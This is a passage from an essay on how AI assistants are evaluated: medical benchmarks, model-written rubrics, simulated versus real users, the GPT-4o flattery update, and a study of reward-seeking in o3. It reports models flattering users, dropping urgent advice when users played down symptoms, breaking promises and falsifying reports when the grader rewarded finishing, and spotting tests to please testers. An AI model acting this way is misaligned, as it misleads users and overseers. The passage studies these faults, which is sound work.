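OpenAI published scores for seven of its models on both versions, ranging from 32% to 60% on the full test and from 83% to 93% on Consensus. Most of the difference between models therefore comes from criteria that did not go through the agreement filter. Those criteria may be harder or may include more personal preferences, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

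The grader was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. That is a low standard if doctors often disagree, as they did when they rated notes from Penda's clinics.

Doctors who wrote their own answers to HealthBench conversations scored lower than OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. Scoring by checklist may also favour a long answer that mentions everything over a short one that deals with the main problem. So the result is good evidence that the models write thorough answers, but much weaker evidence that they would look after patients better than doctors do.

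Average scores can also hide the bad answers that some patients get. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey of medical language models, reports that HealthBench performance dropped by a third in the worst case.

These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models, including several released in 2026, on whole clinical cases. A model had to ask the necessary questions, use the tools the case required, and reach a diagnosis.

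| Model | Correct diagnosis | Necessary questions asked | Required tools used | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 76.5% | 53.8% | 18.9% |

If the test had scored only the diagnosis, all three would have looked nearly ready for a clinic. The gap was even wider for GPT-5.3-codex, which diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but passed only 3.6%.

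### Rubrics that models write

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers have begun to let language models write the rubrics. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested whether such rubrics are a good substitute for physicians' rubrics. They had three models write a rubric for each of 105 HealthBench questions. A fourth model, GPT-5.6 Terra, answered the questions, then edited each answer to try to pass every item on the model-written rubric. The researchers checked whether the edited answer also did better on the physicians' rubric.

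If an answer meets six of a physician's ten criteria before the edit and seven after, it has gained one of the four it was missing, so the transfer is 25%. The average transfer was zero for rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and small but statistically significant for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5.

When answers were deliberately edited to fail the model-written rubric, physicians usually marked them down too. A model-written rubric may therefore help detect falling quality, even if it is a poor goal for training.

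The usual checks had missed this difference. Like Watson's concordance studies, they mostly measured agreement, either by comparing the wording of two rubrics or by testing whether both gave high scores to the same answers. They rated all three models' rubrics as moderately good.

The test is limited because editing an answer isn't the same as training a model, and all the main results come from one answering model. Improving an answer on the physicians' rubric also did little to raise its score on the model-written one, so the two rubrics may cover different things. Rubrics written separately by two physicians might show the same pattern.

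### Simulated users and real people

Developers also use language models to simulate users, now in training as well as testing. A simulated user is a synthetic case that can respond to the assistant. It costs little and can run without breaks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users are more predictable and cooperative than people.

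The best evidence that this matters comes from a randomised study at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what was wrong and what to do, as if they were at home. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever sources they liked.

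The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, according to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, so people did better on this measure without the chatbots.

The gap between the chatbots alone and people using them was much smaller for choosing what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The chatbots alone were right in 56.3% of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. This is arguably the more important decision, and the chatbots were poor at it even without a user.

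Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that researchers inspected 30 conversations by hand and found that people often left out important details. One person with severe stomach pain didn't mention where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Small changes in wording also affected the advice. A user who described a terrible headache with a stiff neck was told to rest in a dark room, while another who wrote that the headache had come on suddenly was told to go to hospital.

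Users also missed useful information in the chatbots' replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Users adopted about 1.33 of them, and only a third of those were right.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated users, who did better than the real ones. Neither the simulated users' results nor multiple-choice medical exams predicted where real conversations would fail, so testing with simulated users can hide a serious fault.

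The participants were also acting from a script and weren't ill. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. The researchers accessed the models through a programming interface, without the instructions that a product like ChatGPT adds.

The models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models were much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Asking more follow-up questions addresses one of the faults Bean's team found, but the figure is the company's own, and more questions don't guarantee better decisions.

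Newer evidence from written cases is mixed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the exam-like format caused some of the failures. When its researchers rewrote such cases as natural messages, the accuracy of five models rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. Artificial tests can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

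Simulated users are a problem outside medicine too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. The AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people because of their cooperativeness and lack of frustration. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Their simulators overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks, underestimated it on hard ones, and were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

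*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It used 909 real maths-tutoring and document-writing conversations. When its simulators had a profile of each user's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because a simulator that rates every assistant too highly can still put them in roughly the right order. Such a simulator could help a developer choose between two versions of an assistant, but not decide whether either is good enough to release.

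### Approval as the target

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a longer account in May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

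An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins 0.78 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.60, even though both answers' scores on each signal are unchanged.

The thumbs data had some value, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a click records how someone felt about an answer at that moment, and people can like an answer that later harms them.

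OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the numbers were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the numbers are good.

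OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The company called it an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own training. Unlike Practice Fusion, it withdrew the product within days and published its reasons.

Rewarding a chatbot for user approval can reward dangerous health advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested chatbots that advise people how urgently they need care, using more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but they often backed down when the simulated user made the symptom sound minor ("literally just a tiny amount"). A person hoping to avoid hospital will probably be pleased with that answer. Because the users were simulated, the test can't show how often this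 happens in practice.

### Pleasing the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

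The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies the same task. If each copy did what its documents said the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader.

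The opposing preferences are essential because, if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a model might have assumed users shared it and changed its behaviour to please them.

The team applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

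| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator. The researchers also used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, its behaviour changed much less.

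To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one each to favour the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and found that the method could mostly tell them apart. But in three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, although the method might be biased towards the grader. Such a bias would make the absolute figures less reliable, but if it were constant, it wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training.

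The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the others. The o3 versions were also unfinished and had no safety training, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT breaks promises.

Reward-seeking is a different problem from a wrong label. Testing against clinical criteria was enough to expose the fault in Epic's billing-code label. A better grader improves a reward-seeking model's behaviour wherever the model predicts that grader will score it, but may not improve it elsewhere. An ordinary test can't reveal the difference because the test is itself a kind of grader.

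None of the clinical software behaved like this. The sepsis model, for example, had no representation of the billing department. The closest parallel is that Penda's clinical officers may have learned which phrases in a note would prevent a red alert.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI assistant can ask users what they need, which Watson couldn't do with oncologists. On KlinikeBench, leading models asked most of the necessary questions. An assistant that asks good questions can also help people who don't know which facts matter. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an assistant that led people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 adults. Clinicians rated the structured conversations about as safe as the plain chatbot's,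 more comprehensive, and better suited to each patient. Participants who had them also more often felt prepared. They answered the survey right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether their appointments went better.

Users can also correct an assistant in the middle of a task, which would have helped the Thai nurses whose photographs Google's system rejected. But accepting every correction creates a new way to fail, so the assistant has to distinguish new facts from what the user wishes were true. In the ChatGPT Health test, a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor multiplied the odds of a change in advice by about 12 in borderline cases, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

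Many requests to AI assistants have no single right answer. A patient either meets a given definition of sepsis or doesn't, but two people who ask for help with a difficult letter may want different letters, and experts can't decide for them which letter is right. In a comparison of medical chatbots, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while laypeople rated them all about the same. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. This is weak evidence, from only five physicians and ten laypeople, but it is a reason to collect both groups' judgements and not average them into one score.

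Finally, many assistants advise people directly, with no professional to review the advice before they act on it. Most of Watson's users were doctors who could reject a bad recommendation. Someone at home with chest pain may have nobody to check with, so an error rate that a hospital could tolerate may be too high for an assistant.

### What developers can do

**Developers should record whose judgement each label reflects.** They could store each rating with the rater's profession and country, the date, and whether anyone else agreed. They should also mark ratings and rubrics that a model produced. HealthBench Consensus shows that this is practical for at least part of a large test. Developers could then report scores separately for agreed and disputed criteria, and find outdated labels when medical advice changes. No study has shown that such records improve an assistant, but without them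 nobody can tell whether a label reflects a shared standard or one person's habit.

**A decision to release an assistant needs a test with real users.** Simulated users are good enough for finding obvious faults and perhaps for ranking versions. The real users should include some who write in different dialects and some who know little about the subject. The test also needs a control group without the assistant, since that comparison showed that Bean's participants gained nothing. By the standard formula, about 240 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 47% and 34.5%. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, compares this kind of testing to clinical trials of new medicines.

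**Developers should measure outcomes as well as agreement.** An outcome might be whether a coding assistant's program still works a month later, or whether someone who asked for health advice went to the right place for care. Outcomes can be slow and expensive to measure, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult showed, so developers will still need rubrics for everyday work, but they can at least check occasionally that higher rubric scores go with better outcomes. The experiment by Skalnes and colleagues is an easier, early version of that check. It tests whether gains on one standard appear on another before anyone trains on it.

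**Tracking disuse.** Use of SHAKED fell by more than half in four weeks, although experts approved of its advice. Developers of assistants should follow the same people for months, note which tasks they stop bringing, and ask people who leave why they left. Thumbs-up data misses people who have stopped using the assistant. High usage can also mislead, since GPT-4o's flattery pleased the people who tried it. This advice rests mainly on evidence from clinical tools and is less certain for general assistants, which people use for many more things.

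**Users should be able to see who set the goal.** Doctors who saw Practice Fusion's pain alert had no easy way to learn that a drug company's marketers had helped design it. The developer of an AI assistant could publish who pays for the assistant's recommendations, which reward signals are used to train it, and when these change. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. Journalists, researchers and large customers would read such notices, even though most users wouldn't.

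Publishing a goal does not ensure that a model will follow it. The late version of o3 could recall from its documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but it still broke its promise. Developers would also need to publish tests of whether a model follows the stated goal after learning that its grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues gave the model this information through training instead of the prompt, because capable models can recognise a conflict in the prompt as a test and give the answer they expect the tester to want.
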